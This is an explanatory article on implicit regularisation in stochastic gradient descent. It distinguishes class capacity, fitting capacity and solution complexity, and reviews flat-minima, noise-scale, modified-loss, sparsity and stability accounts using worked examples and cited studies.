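# Does stochastic gradient descent make neural networks simpler? Implicit regularisation and the number of samples a network can fit

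## What do implicit regularisation, complexity and fitting capacity mean?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way to train neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind modern image classifiers and language models. It adjusts a network's parameters, or weights, in small steps, each based on a small random batch of training examples. The trained networks often perform well on new data even when they have enough parameters to memorise every training example. The usual explanation is implicit regularisation, the tendency of the training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others without a term in the loss that favours them. The popular version of this explanation is that SGD makes networks simpler.

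*Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which SGD fitted more training samples perfectly than full-batch gradient descent, which uses every example at every step. The advantage appeared when the samples had their correct labels and vanished when the labels were random. Whether this counts against the idea that SGD makes networks simpler depends on what "simpler" means. Researchers use "complexity" for at least three different quantities, and a training method can lower one while leaving another unchanged or even raising it.

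### How training works

Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, uses the example of telling cats from dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels amounts to 30,000 numbers, which the network has to map to 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. The experimenter splits the labelled pictures into a training set and a test set. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels, and training changes the parameters to reduce the average loss on the training set. Test accuracy is the share of test pictures that the trained network classifies correctly. A separate test set is needed because a network could memorise the answers for its training pictures, which would not help it classify others. The generalisation gap is the difference between accuracy on the training set and accuracy on new data.

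Full-batch gradient descent changes the parameters, written together as θ, by the rule

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \epsilon\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla \ell_k(\theta)$$

Here K is the number of training examples, ℓ_k is the loss on example k, and the gradient ∇ℓ_k is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The learning rate ε sets the size of the step. SGD uses the same rule with a smaller sum:

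$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \epsilon\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{k\in\Lambda}\nabla \ell_k(\theta)$$

where Λ is a random batch of B examples, drawn afresh for every step. With 50,000 training examples and batches of 100, one pass through the data gives 500 SGD updates and a single full-batch update. Averaged over all the batches that could have come up, the SGD step equals the full-batch step. Any one SGD step misses that average by a random amount, and this is the sampling noise to which many accounts of implicit regularisation appeal. Hanada notes that the two methods become equivalent as the learning rate shrinks towards zero, so whatever the noise does, it does at the finite learning rates that people use in practice.

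An explicit regulariser is something the experimenter deliberately adds to restrain the network. The most common is weight decay, which adds a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖ is the norm of the parameters (the square root of the sum of their squares) and λ sets the penalty's strength. Each update then also shrinks every parameter by a small fraction of its value. Another regulariser, dropout, randomly sets parts of a layer's output to zero during training.

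Implicit regularisation needs no such addition. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, traces it to the algorithm, the initial parameter values, how the model is parameterised, and the path of training. Zhao does not list randomness as a requirement, and full-batch gradient descent can have an implicit regularisation of its own, so it must be clear whether a claim about SGD concerns gradient descent in general or the sampling noise in particular. Zhao also warns that implicit regularisation does not guarantee good generalisation, since training's preference for certain solutions may not suit the data.

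### Why there is anything to prefer

An overparameterised model has more parameters than training samples. In linear regression, for example, each sample gives one equation and each parameter is one unknown. If there are more unknowns than equations and the equations are independent, infinitely many parameter settings solve them all exactly, whatever the targets are. These settings interpolate the data, which means that they fit every training example perfectly. Because they all have zero training loss, the loss alone does not determine which one training finds. That depends on other aspects of the training procedure, and it matters because the settings can behave quite differently on new inputs.

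Neural networks can be overparameterised too. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n samples that have d numbers each. They trained networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, cropped to 2,352 numbers per image. A two-layer network would need only 102,352 weights to produce any labelling of those images, and one of the networks they trained had about 1.65 million.

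The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The parameter count is also a much poorer guide to how many samples a model can fit for networks than for linear regression. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that standard training often reaches a perfect fit only on sets with far fewer samples than the network has parameters. A network with more parameters than training samples can therefore still fail to fit its training set.

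### Three quantities that go by the name of complexity

Class capacity is how many labellings a family of models can produce across all settings of its parameters, regardless of which setting training finds. The family is usually all the functions that one architecture can compute. The number of parameters is only a rough proxy for class capacity. For example, classifiers that take the sign of sin(ax) have one parameter, a, but a suitable, large enough value of a can match any pattern of labels on any number of suitably chosen points.

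The standard way to put a number on class capacity for a particular set of inputs is Rademacher complexity. For a family H of functions that output +1 or −1, and inputs x₁ to xₙ, it is

$$\mathrm{Rad}_n(H)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{\sigma\in\{-1,+1\}^n}\;\max_{h\in H}\;\frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1)+\dots+\sigma_n h(x_n)}{n}$$

Each σᵢ is a random label for input xᵢ, set to +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip. The fraction on the right measures how well a function h matches these labels, and equals 1 if h matches all of them and 0 if it matches half. The maximum is the best score of any function in the family, and the outer sum averages this maximum over all 2ⁿ possible sequences of flips.

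Two points on a line have four possible labellings. The family of all functions that output −1 to the left of some cut-off and +1 to the right can produce three of them, which score 1 each. No cut-off produces the fourth, with +1 on the left and −1 on the right. The best any cut-off can do is get one of the two points right, which scores 0. The Rademacher complexity is the average of the four scores, 3/4. A family with only one function scores 0 on average, and a family that can produce every labelling scores 1.

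The point of the quantity is that it bounds the error on new data. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, give the usual form for two-class problems. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, every function in the family satisfies

$$\text{error on new data}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\mathrm{Rad}_n(H)+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

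With 50,000 samples and δ at 5%, the last term is about 0.018, so the Rademacher term largely determines how useful the bound is. If that term is close to 0, a function that does well in training must also do well on new data. If it is close to 1, the bound allows an error rate of 100% and guarantees nothing. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the term is close to 1 for large networks, because the ones they trained could fit random labels. Such networks may still generalise, but class capacity cannot explain why.

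SGD has no effect on class capacity. Replacing it with full-batch gradient descent does not change the architecture, so the network can still compute the same set of functions. People who credit SGD with reducing complexity must therefore mean something other than class capacity.

Fitting capacity, the largest number of samples that a given model and training procedure fit perfectly in practice, is a better candidate. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard empirical measure, effective model complexity (EMC). EMC depends on the whole training procedure, so training the same network for longer increases it. Fitting capacity also depends on the labels. A linear model with two weights can fit a million samples if the targets are a linear function of the inputs, but in general only two if the targets are random numbers.

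It is easy to mistake fitting capacity for class capacity. Nobody can compute the maximum in the Rademacher formula for a modern network, so, as Becker and colleagues explain, researchers approximate it by training the network on random labels with SGD or a similar optimiser. Training returns only the best function that the optimiser managed to reach, so the result measures fitting capacity on random labels, which can be lower than the capacity of the class.

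Solution complexity is how complicated a single trained function is. Common measures include the norm of the weights, sharpness (how steeply the loss curves upwards around the solution) and description length (roughly the number of bits needed to specify the function). These measures may not agree. Vardi (2022) uses this sense of complexity in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, where he describes gradient methods as implicitly minimising some measure of a network's complexity and calls finding the right measure for each setting a challenging puzzle.

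### A preference that costs no fitting ability

A linear model with two weights can fit one training example in infinitely many ways. Suppose the input is (1, 2), the target is 5, and the model's prediction is w₁ + 2w₂. The weights (1, 2) fit the example exactly, since 1 + 4 = 5. So do the weights (5, 0) and every other point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5.

If gradient descent starts from (0, 0) on the loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², every update adds a multiple of (1, 2) to the weights, because the gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the input, (1, 2). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (0.5, 1), where the prediction is 2.5, and the second moves them to (0.75, 1.5), where it is 3.75. The error halves at each step, and the weights approach (1, 2). They can never approach (5, 0), which also gives zero loss, because it is not a multiple of (1, 2).

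The end point is also the exact solution with the smallest norm. Every exact solution has the form (1, 2) + t(2, −1). Since these two vectors are at right angles, the squared norm is 5 + 5t², which is smallest when t = 0. The solution (5, 0) corresponds to t = 2 and has a squared norm of 25. So gradient descent selects the simplest solution, as measured by norm, even though the loss contains no penalty.

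If the target is −10 instead, gradient descent from zero ends at (−2, −4), which fits exactly. For any target y, it ends at (y/5, 2y/5). The model can still fit every target that it could fit without the preference, so the preference reduces solution complexity without changing fitting capacity.

Weight decay behaves differently on the same problem. With λ = 1, the best weights are about (0.83, 1.67) and the prediction is 4.17, so the penalty reduces the norm but the fit is no longer exact. The weights return to (1, 2) only as λ approaches zero. Zhao proves that this limit holds for linear regression generally, whenever an exact solution exists. An explicit penalty can therefore make the fit worse, whereas an implicit preference only chooses among perfect fits.

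With one training example, SGD and full-batch gradient descent are the same procedure, so sampling noise plays no part here. Zhang and colleagues point out that each SGD step in a linear model adds a multiple of a training input to the weights. Weights that start at zero therefore remain a combination of the inputs, and the only perfect fit they can reach is the one with the smallest norm. Full-batch gradient descent reaches the same solution, however many examples there are. In linear regression, the preference for small-norm solutions therefore comes from gradient descent itself, and evidence for an effect specific to SGD has to come from elsewhere.

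The preference also depends on the starting point and on how the model is written. Vardi states the general rule that linear regression converges to the solution nearest to the starting point. Starting from (4, 0), the weights end at (4.2, 0.4), with a norm almost twice as large as before. Zhao analyses the case where each weight is the square of an underlying parameter and training adjusts that parameter. From a very small positive start, the weights then approach (0, 2.5), the non-negative solution with the smallest sum. This version of the model cannot fit a target of −10 because its weights are never negative, so rewriting the model has reduced its class capacity.

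Even where training finds the smallest-norm solution, a small norm is weak evidence of good generalisation. Zhang and colleagues computed such solutions for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Preprocessing the images raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390 and cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%. Sharpness doesn't distinguish between solutions in the two-weight example either, because the loss has the same curvature at every point along the line of solutions, which makes (5, 0) and (1, 2) equally simple by that measure.

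### What "SGD reduces complexity" could mean

The claim that SGD makes neural networks simpler could mean that, among the networks that fit the training data, SGD ends at one with a smaller norm, lower sharpness or a shorter description than full-batch gradient descent does. It could also mean that a network trained with SGD can fit fewer samples. The linear example shows that a preference for simple solutions need not reduce fitting capacity.

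Recent writing still conflates how much data a network can fit with how complex its trained solution is. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Johannsen (2026) writes that implicit regularisation "may constrain the effective capacity" of networks, which sounds like a claim about fitting. Elsewhere the paper states that the optimiser's biases reduce the functional complexity of the resulting model, which is a claim about solutions. In its experiments, small batches gave flatter solutions and lower test error than large batches, with the largest curvature differing by a factor of 11.8. These results are evidence about solutions, and would be compatible with small batches fitting more data, less data or the same amount.

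To test whether SGD limits how much a network can fit, an experimenter has to hold the architecture and data source fixed, give both methods a fair chance to finish training, and count how many samples each can fit. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did this kind of count and described the outcome as "contrasting with conventional views of implicit regularization". It does contrast with the view that SGD limits how much a network can fit. It would count against the claim that SGD favours simple solutions only if favouring simple solutions always meant fitting less data, which is false in linear regression.

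## Why is SGD thought to favour simpler solutions?

The standard account is about which solution training reaches, and little of it bears directly on how many samples a network can fit. It combines several arguments that researchers developed separately. In some, a simple solution is one where the surrounding loss is flat. In others, it is one with small gradients on individual batches or few nonzero weights. Another argument, based on algorithmic stability, doesn't use a notion of simplicity.

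### Small batches and flat minima

Flat minima are considered simple because they have a short description length. If small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, each weight can be written with few decimal places, so the solution takes few bits to specify. At a sharp minimum, the same rounding would make the fit much worse. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber described flat minima in these terms in 1997.

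Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, 2016) linked flatness to batch size. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. They trained until the loss stopped improving and repeated every run five times. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around each solution for the highest training loss and recorded its rise above the loss at the solution, scaled to adjust for that loss.

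| Network and data | Test accuracy, batch of 256 | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, batch of 256 | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
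| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

Training with small batches gave higher test accuracy every time, and the large-batch solutions were between 9 and 220 times as sharp. Around the large-batch solutions, the loss rose steeply along only roughly 5% of the directions in parameter space and was fairly flat along the rest.

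Keskar and colleagues attributed the pattern to sampling noise. A small batch gives a rough estimate of the gradient, and the errors push the weights out of narrow valleys but are too small to push them out of wide ones. A large batch gives a more accurate gradient, so training settles in whichever valley it first enters. Consistent with this, switching to large batches after only a few epochs (passes through the data) of small-batch training did not improve test accuracy.

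The experiments show less about SGD than their reputation suggests. Both arms used Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight, and the large batch was still a sample of the training data. Training accuracy averaged at least 98% in every arm, so the experiments compare solutions that fit the data about equally well.

Larger batches also mean fewer updates per epoch. On CIFAR-10, a batch of 5,000 gives about a twentieth as many as a batch of 256. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, describes later experiments in which researchers attributed the drop in test accuracy to too few updates and eliminated it by adjusting the number of updates. Other researchers raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, building up to the full rate gradually, and trained on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy.

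Even in the original findings, whether small-batch solutions were simpler depends on how simplicity is measured. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) points out that Keskar and colleagues found small-batch weights farther from their starting values than large-batch weights. The small-batch solutions were simpler as measured by flatness, but not by distance from the start, which gradient descent keeps small in linear regression.

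### Where the noise scale comes from

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, put the noise argument into equations. They wrote each SGD step as a full-batch step plus a random error. For a batch of B examples the error has mean zero and covariance C/B, where C is the covariance of the gradients of individual examples. They then treated the sequence of steps as samples from a continuous random process, a stochastic differential equation:

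$$d\theta=-\nabla L(\theta)\,dt+\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{B}}\;R(\theta)\,dW$$

Here L is the training loss, dW is a stream of independent random nudges, and R is a matrix with RRᵀ = C, which gives the nudges the right covariance. Simulating this equation in time steps of length ε recovers the SGD rule. The learning rate and batch size appear only as the ratio ε/B, called the noise scale, so doubling both should leave training about the same.

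The link to sharpness comes from asking what happens near a minimum. Take a single direction, let z be the distance from the bottom, and let the loss be ½hz², where h is the curvature. If the gradient noise in this direction has variance c/B, one SGD step multiplies z by (1 − εh) and adds a random error with variance ε²c/B. After many steps the shrinking and the noise balance, and the variance V of z satisfies

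$$V=(1-\epsilon h)^2V+\frac{\epsilon^2c}{B},\qquad\text{so}\qquad V\approx\frac{\epsilon c}{2Bh}\quad\text{when }\epsilon h\text{ is small.}$$

The average loss is ½hV, which equals εc/(4B). Jastrzębski and colleagues assumed that the noise covariance equals the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In one direction this means c = h. Adding up all directions then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L]=\frac{\epsilon}{4B}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

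where the trace Tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures. With a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 100, SGD hovers at an average loss of 0.25 in a minimum whose trace is 1,000, and at 0.025 in one whose trace is 100. With batches of 1,000 both figures fall by a factor of ten. If two runs end at the same loss, then, the run with the higher noise scale must be in the flatter minimum.

The formula assumes that the loss near the end of training is quadratic with a minimum value of zero, and that C equals H. The connection to sharpness comes entirely from the second assumption. Without it, the average loss is εc/(4B), which does not depend on the curvature.

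A two-class linear model with logistic loss shows when the second assumption fails. If the model's probabilities match how often each label occurs, the noise and the curvature are equal on average. But if the model assigns probability p to the correct label of every training example, the squared gradient contains a factor (1 − p)² and the curvature a factor p(1 − p), so the curvature is p/(1 − p) times the squared gradient. This ratio is nine at p = 0.9 and grows as the fit improves.

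Measurements on networks are consistent with this. In *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, Luo and Wang (2020) trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with nine combinations of batch size and learning rate. The trace of the Hessian was 2.4 to 11.8 times the trace of the gradient covariance. Sharpness, measured by the Hessian trace, did not fall steadily as the noise scale rose. The trace was lowest, about 22 million, at a noise scale of 0.0008, and was about 46 million at the highest noise scale, 0.005.

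The formula also doesn't determine which minimum SGD reaches, since it describes only how high the loss stays within one. Jastrzębski and colleagues addressed that with a separate argument, which assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions and that training runs long enough to visit every minimum in proportion to its long-run probability. Under these assumptions, a higher noise scale gives a minimum's width more influence, relative to its depth, on where SGD ends up. They describe the assumptions as too restrictive to apply directly to practical networks.

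Their experiments are better evidence than the theory. On CIFAR-10, learning curves were nearly the same when they scaled batch size and learning rate by the same factor. Four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, reached flatter solutions and better validation accuracy at higher noise scales. They also studied how the ratio of learning rate to batch size affects memorisation, which is more directly related to fitting than flatness is.

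More noise does not always improve test accuracy. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le (2017) used the same kind of equation and trained a small network on 1,000 MNIST images at a fixed learning rate. Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size, and the network failed to train with batches smaller than about ten examples. The best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate, as expected if the ratio of the two is what matters. Small batches gave no benefit in linear models, which Smith and Le attribute to the convex loss having no sharp minima to avoid.

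### Can a solution be sharp and simple at once?

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that sharpness depends on how the network is parameterised. Their main example uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by a positive number α and dividing the weights out of it by α leaves the network's output unchanged for every input.

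The smallest such network has output w₂·ReLU(w₁x). With one training example, whose input and target are both 1, the loss for positive w₁ is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², and any positive weights whose product is 1 fit the example. The trace of the Hessian at such a point is w₁² + w₂², which equals 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (0.1, 10), even though the two settings compute the same function and so generalise equally well.

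Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum of such a network with some curvature can be rescaled into an equivalent one that is as sharp as one likes. In deep networks the rescaling can make many curvatures large at once, so counting the sharp directions does not help. Measuring flatness by the volume of the connected region with nearly the same loss does not work either, because that volume is infinite for every minimum. Keskar and colleagues had also searched for high loss inside random low-dimensional slices of weight space, and again found the large-batch solutions sharper. Dinh and colleagues could not show that rescaling causes a similar problem for this measure, but it too fails if the network can be rewritten more freely, for example by splitting each weight vector into a length and a direction.

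Jastrzębski and colleagues replied that sharp equivalents of flat minima exist but that SGD does not end at them. This defends the claim that flatness correlates with generalisation among the solutions that training reaches, but gives up the claim that flatness makes a function generalise.

Smith and Le looked for a quantity that survives rescaling, and proposed the Bayesian evidence, which is the probability that a model assigns to the training labels when one averages over all settings of its weights. Near a minimum with loss C₀ (weight decay included) it is roughly

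$$\exp\Big\{-\Big(C_0+\tfrac12\sum_i\ln\frac{h_i}{\lambda}\Big)\Big\}$$

where the hᵢ are the curvatures and λ is the strength of weight decay. Measuring a weight in units ten times as large multiplies its curvature by 100. It also multiplies the matching weight-decay coefficient by 100, so the ratio stays the same. Flat minima still score better, but only relative to how widely the weights were expected to range in the first place. The cost is practical. The argument needs a prior range for the weights, which training without weight decay does not supply, and Smith and Le could not compute the evidence for deep networks.

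Even with the parameterisation fixed, flatness is an unreliable guide to generalisation. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks and found three situations, depending on the data and the architecture. In the first, flatness provably implies generalisation. In the second, some of the flattest networks fail on new data, and so do algorithms designed to minimise sharpness. In the third, some of the flattest networks also fail on new data, but the same algorithms still generalise, so something other than flatness must be responsible.

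### The modified loss

*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) analyses the average path SGD follows when each epoch uses every example once, in random order. Its explanation does not rely on SGD escaping from valleys.

Suppose an epoch has two batches, whose gradients at the current weights are g₁ and g₂. The first step moves the weights by −εg₁. This changes the second batch's gradient by about −εH₂g₁, where H₂ is the Hessian of that batch's loss. The two steps together therefore move the weights by −ε(g₁ + g₂) + ε²H₂g₁. In the opposite order the last term is ε²H₁g₂, and the average over the two orders is

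$$-\epsilon(g_1+g_2)+\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,(H_2g_1+H_1g_2)$$

Gradient flow is the smooth path that gradient descent follows as the learning rate shrinks to zero. Over the same stretch of training it moves the weights by −ε(g₁ + g₂) + ½ε²(H₁ + H₂)(g₁ + g₂). Multiplying out the last product gives four terms, and SGD has only two of them. It lacks H₁g₁ and H₂g₂ because it never takes a second look at a batch after stepping on it. Now H₁g₁ is half the gradient of ‖g₁‖², so the missing terms amount to an extra downhill move on ‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖². With m batches per epoch, the average path of SGD is close to gradient flow on the modified loss

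$$\tilde L(\theta)=L(\theta)+\frac{\epsilon}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\|\nabla \hat L_k(\theta)\|^2$$

where L̂ₖ is the loss on batch k. For full-batch gradient descent the penalty is (ε/4)‖∇L‖². SGD has this too, plus a term for how much the batch gradients differ from one another, and the extra term is proportional to the noise scale when batches are small.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and two training examples with losses 1.5(w − 1)² and 0.5(w + 1)², and the batch size is 1 and the learning rate 0.1. The gradients are 3(w − 1) and w + 1, so the average gradient is 2w − 1 and full-batch gradient descent settles at w = 0.5. The penalty is 0.0125 × [9(w − 1)² + (w + 1)²]. Adding its slope to the average gradient gives 2.25w − 1.2, so the penalty moves the minimum from 0.5 to about 0.533.

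One can check this against SGD itself. A step on the first example turns w into 0.7w + 0.3, and a step on the second turns it into 0.9w − 0.1. An epoch therefore gives 0.63w + 0.17 if the first example comes first and 0.63w + 0.23 if the second does. Averaged over the two orders, the update is 0.63w + 0.2, and w settles at 0.541. The modified loss predicts about four fifths of this shift away from 0.5, and higher-order terms account for the rest. At a learning rate of 0.01, the modified loss gives 0.5037 and SGD gives 0.5038.

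The weight moves towards 1, where the steeper example has its minimum. The training loss is slightly higher there than at 0.5, so SGD's bias worsens the fit in this case. This happens because no value of w minimises the loss on both examples. If the second loss is 0.5(w − 1)² instead, both examples have their minimum at 1, and every epoch multiplies the distance to 1 by 0.63, whichever example comes first. SGD and full-batch gradient descent then both end at w = 1.

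The same holds in general. At a solution that fits every example, the gradient of every batch is zero and so is the penalty. Smith and colleagues note that the original and the modified loss share their global minima when the model can interpolate the data. Nothing in the penalty rules out a perfect fit, and it gives no reason to expect SGD to fit fewer samples. It also assigns the same value, zero, to all perfect fits, so it can affect which one training reaches only along the way. For squared error with batch size 1, the penalty is

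$$\frac{\epsilon}{2m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\ell_k\,\|\nabla f_k\|^2$$

where ℓₖ is the loss on example k and ∇fₖ is the gradient of the network's output for that example. At a perfect fit the average of ‖∇fₖ‖² is the trace of the Hessian. So the penalty steers training away from sharp regions while the loss is still substantial, and it fades as the fit becomes perfect.

Smith and colleagues tested the idea by adding the penalty to the loss. They trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs at a learning rate of 2⁻⁹, which is too low for the best test accuracy. The penalty raised test accuracy and worked best at a strength of 2⁻⁶, which was also the best learning rate without it. This is good evidence that the benefit of a large learning rate comes from something like the modified loss. However, the derivation assumes that the learning rate times the number of batches per epoch is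 small, and at a learning rate of 2⁻⁶ the product is about 24. They call the approximation extreme, and the derivation describes only the average of many runs.

Another experiment compares this account with the stochastic differential equation. Smith and colleagues split each ordinary step into n smaller steps on the same batch. To first order this leaves the random process unchanged, so if the noise scale governs generalisation, test accuracy should stay about the same. But under the modified loss, the penalty becomes n times weaker. Test accuracy at the best learning rate fell from 93.5% with one step per batch to 88.8% with sixteen, which favours the modified loss, at least for this network and data.

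With label noise, the penalty can favour some solutions over others that fit equally well, because examples with noisy labels keep non-zero gradients. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reproduce its input by multiplying it by a and then by b, with random noise added to every target and fresh examples at each step. Any a and b with ab = 1 are equally good. For these solutions, the expected squared gradient is 4(a² + b²), which is 17 at (2, ½) and 8 at (1, 1). In their runs, SGD first reached the curve ab = 1 and then drifted along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), where the squared gradient is lowest on the curve.

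Every point on that curve computes the same function, so the drift selects a way of storing that function without making it simpler. The selected weights need not have the smallest norm either. In larger versions where label noise was stronger on some outputs than on others, SGD settled away from the solution with all trained weights at zero, even with weight decay. When each weight matrix was written as a product of two matrices, which leaves the set of possible functions unchanged, the weights collapsed to zero without weight decay. Arditi and colleagues have not proved that SGD always converges to the minimum of the penalty, and some of their runs with more complicated noise deviated from the prediction.

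### Sparse and low-rank solutions

A weight vector is sparse if most of its entries are zero, and a matrix has low rank if all its rows are weighted sums of a few of them. Both kinds of solution can be described with relatively few numbers. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 5 needs about 10,000 numbers instead of a million.

The model w = uv, where training adjusts u and v, shows how noise can favour sparsity. Let g be the derivative of the current batch's loss with respect to w. One SGD step with learning rate ε changes u to u − εgv and v to v − εgu, so u² − v² becomes (1 − ε²g²)(u² − v²). Gradient flow would keep this difference constant, but each finite step with a non-zero gradient shrinks it, provided the steps are not too large. Full-batch gradient descent stops shrinking it at a minimum, where g is zero. SGD keeps shrinking it there because the gradients of single batches are not all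 zero unless the model fits every example.

Once u² and v² are equal, small values of w = uv take up more of the weight space than large ones. In *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) calculate a weighting of 1/|w|, which they interpret as a preference for weights near zero. This interpretation assumes that w changes much faster than u² − v². They then rewrote the model so that the same mechanism favours weights of −1 and +1, and the bias shifted to those values. Sparsity here therefore depends on both SGD and the formula w = uv.

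For matrices, the usual setting is matrix factorisation, in which training adjusts two or more matrices so that their product matches some known entries. Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan (2021) summarise this work in *SGD: The Role of Implicit Regularization, Batch-size and Multiple Epochs*. With two factors, training behaves as if it penalised the nuclear norm, the sum of the product's singular values, which favours low rank. With more factors, no norm describes the behaviour, and rank is a better description. Kale et al. add that most existing theory of why SGD works for overparameterised networks applies equally to gradient descent on the full training loss, so it cannot explain an advantage of small batches.

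### Stability

Algorithmic stability measures how much the trained model depends on any single training example. If swapping one example for another changes the loss on any input by at most some small amount, the expected difference between training loss and loss on new data is at most that amount too. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) proved in *Train faster, generalize better* that SGD is stable in this sense when it takes few steps.

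The proof compares two runs that process the same positions in the same order, on training sets that differ in one example. Assume that each example's loss is convex, that its slope is never more than G, and that the learning rate is small enough for its curvature. A step on a shared example cannot then drive the two runs apart. A step on the differing example can add at most 2εG to the distance between them, and with K examples and batch size 1 the chance of drawing it is 1/K. After T steps the expected distance is at most 2εGT/K. Multiplying by G turns distance into loss, and with learning rates εₜ that vary over time the bound, in the form that Zhao gives, is

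$$\frac{2G^2}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t$$

With G = 1, K = 50,000 and a constant learning rate of 0.1, the bound is 0.2 after one epoch and 2 after ten. It grows in proportion to training time, and people often train networks for hundreds of epochs to reach a perfect fit. Hardt and colleagues also give a bound for non-convex losses, and again stress the value of short training.

This argument does not show that sampling noise helps. In the same convex setting, a full-batch step always includes the differing example, but with weight 1/K, so it also adds at most 2εG/K. The bound per step is the same, and the total bound grows with the number and size of the steps. SGD takes many more steps per epoch, so full-batch gradient descent has the better guarantee for the same number of passes through the data.

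This does not directly contradict *Train longer, generalize better*, despite the opposite advice in its title. A stability bound is a worst-case limit on the difference between training and test loss, and it can rise while test accuracy improves. But a bound that loosens throughout training cannot explain why long training works.

*A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) uses the modified loss to connect SGD more closely to the generalisation gap. The expected gap depends on the algorithm's variability, and the paper splits a bound on that variability into two parts. The first comes from the spread of the batch gradients, and the penalty in the modified loss reduces it. SGD does not reduce the second, and the paper proposes adding an explicit regulariser for it.

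### Can one always write the preference as a penalty?

Kale and colleagues proved that SGD's implicit regularisation is not always equivalent to adding a fixed penalty to the training loss. They studied problems in which the loss on new data is convex, although the losses on individual examples need not be. For any penalty chosen before seeing the data, there is such a problem on which minimising the training loss plus the penalty leaves an error that does not shrink as the sample grows. A single pass of SGD on the same problem has an error of order 1/√n for n examples.

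In their construction, the loss on each example is plus or minus the distance from the weights to a target, measured only over coordinates chosen by random bits. The sign is plus with probability 0.6, so the average loss over all possible examples is lowest at the target. But if the number of coordinates is exponential in n, some coordinate will probably count only in examples with a minus sign. Moving the weights along that coordinate lowers the training loss and raises the loss on new data. A penalty on the squared norm that is strong enough to prevent this also pulls the weights away from the target, and the full proof extends the idea to every penalty. SGD avoids this problem because, in a single pass, each step uses an example that no earlier step has used, so on average it moves downhill on the loss for new data.

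In the same setting they proved that full-batch gradient descent can do worse than SGD. On one problem its error is at least of order n^(−5/12), up to logarithmic factors, whatever the learning rate and number of steps. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the error bounds for a million examples are about 0.003 for full-batch gradient descent and 0.001 for SGD.

These results do not refute the modified loss, because the theorem covers penalties fixed in advance, whereas the modified loss penalises gradients on the actual training batches. Kale and colleagues point out that if a penalty may depend on the data without restriction, the question becomes trivial, since one can always write a penalty whose minimum is whatever the algorithm returned. A claim that SGD has an implicit regulariser is therefore informative only when someone can state the formula beforehand, as Smith and colleagues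 did. The proofs also rely on artificial problems, and the one closest to a neural network uses a two-layer model whose first layer scales each input separately.

Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, estimate the penalty from training runs. They treat the trained weights as the minimum of the training loss plus an unknown penalty. The two gradients cancel at such a minimum, so the gradient of the penalty is minus the gradient of the loss, which can be computed. In the two-weight example with weight decay, the weights were (0.83, 1.67) and the prediction fell short of the target by 0.83, so the gradient of the loss is −0.83 × (1, 2). This is exactly minus the weights, so the method returns the correct λ of 1.

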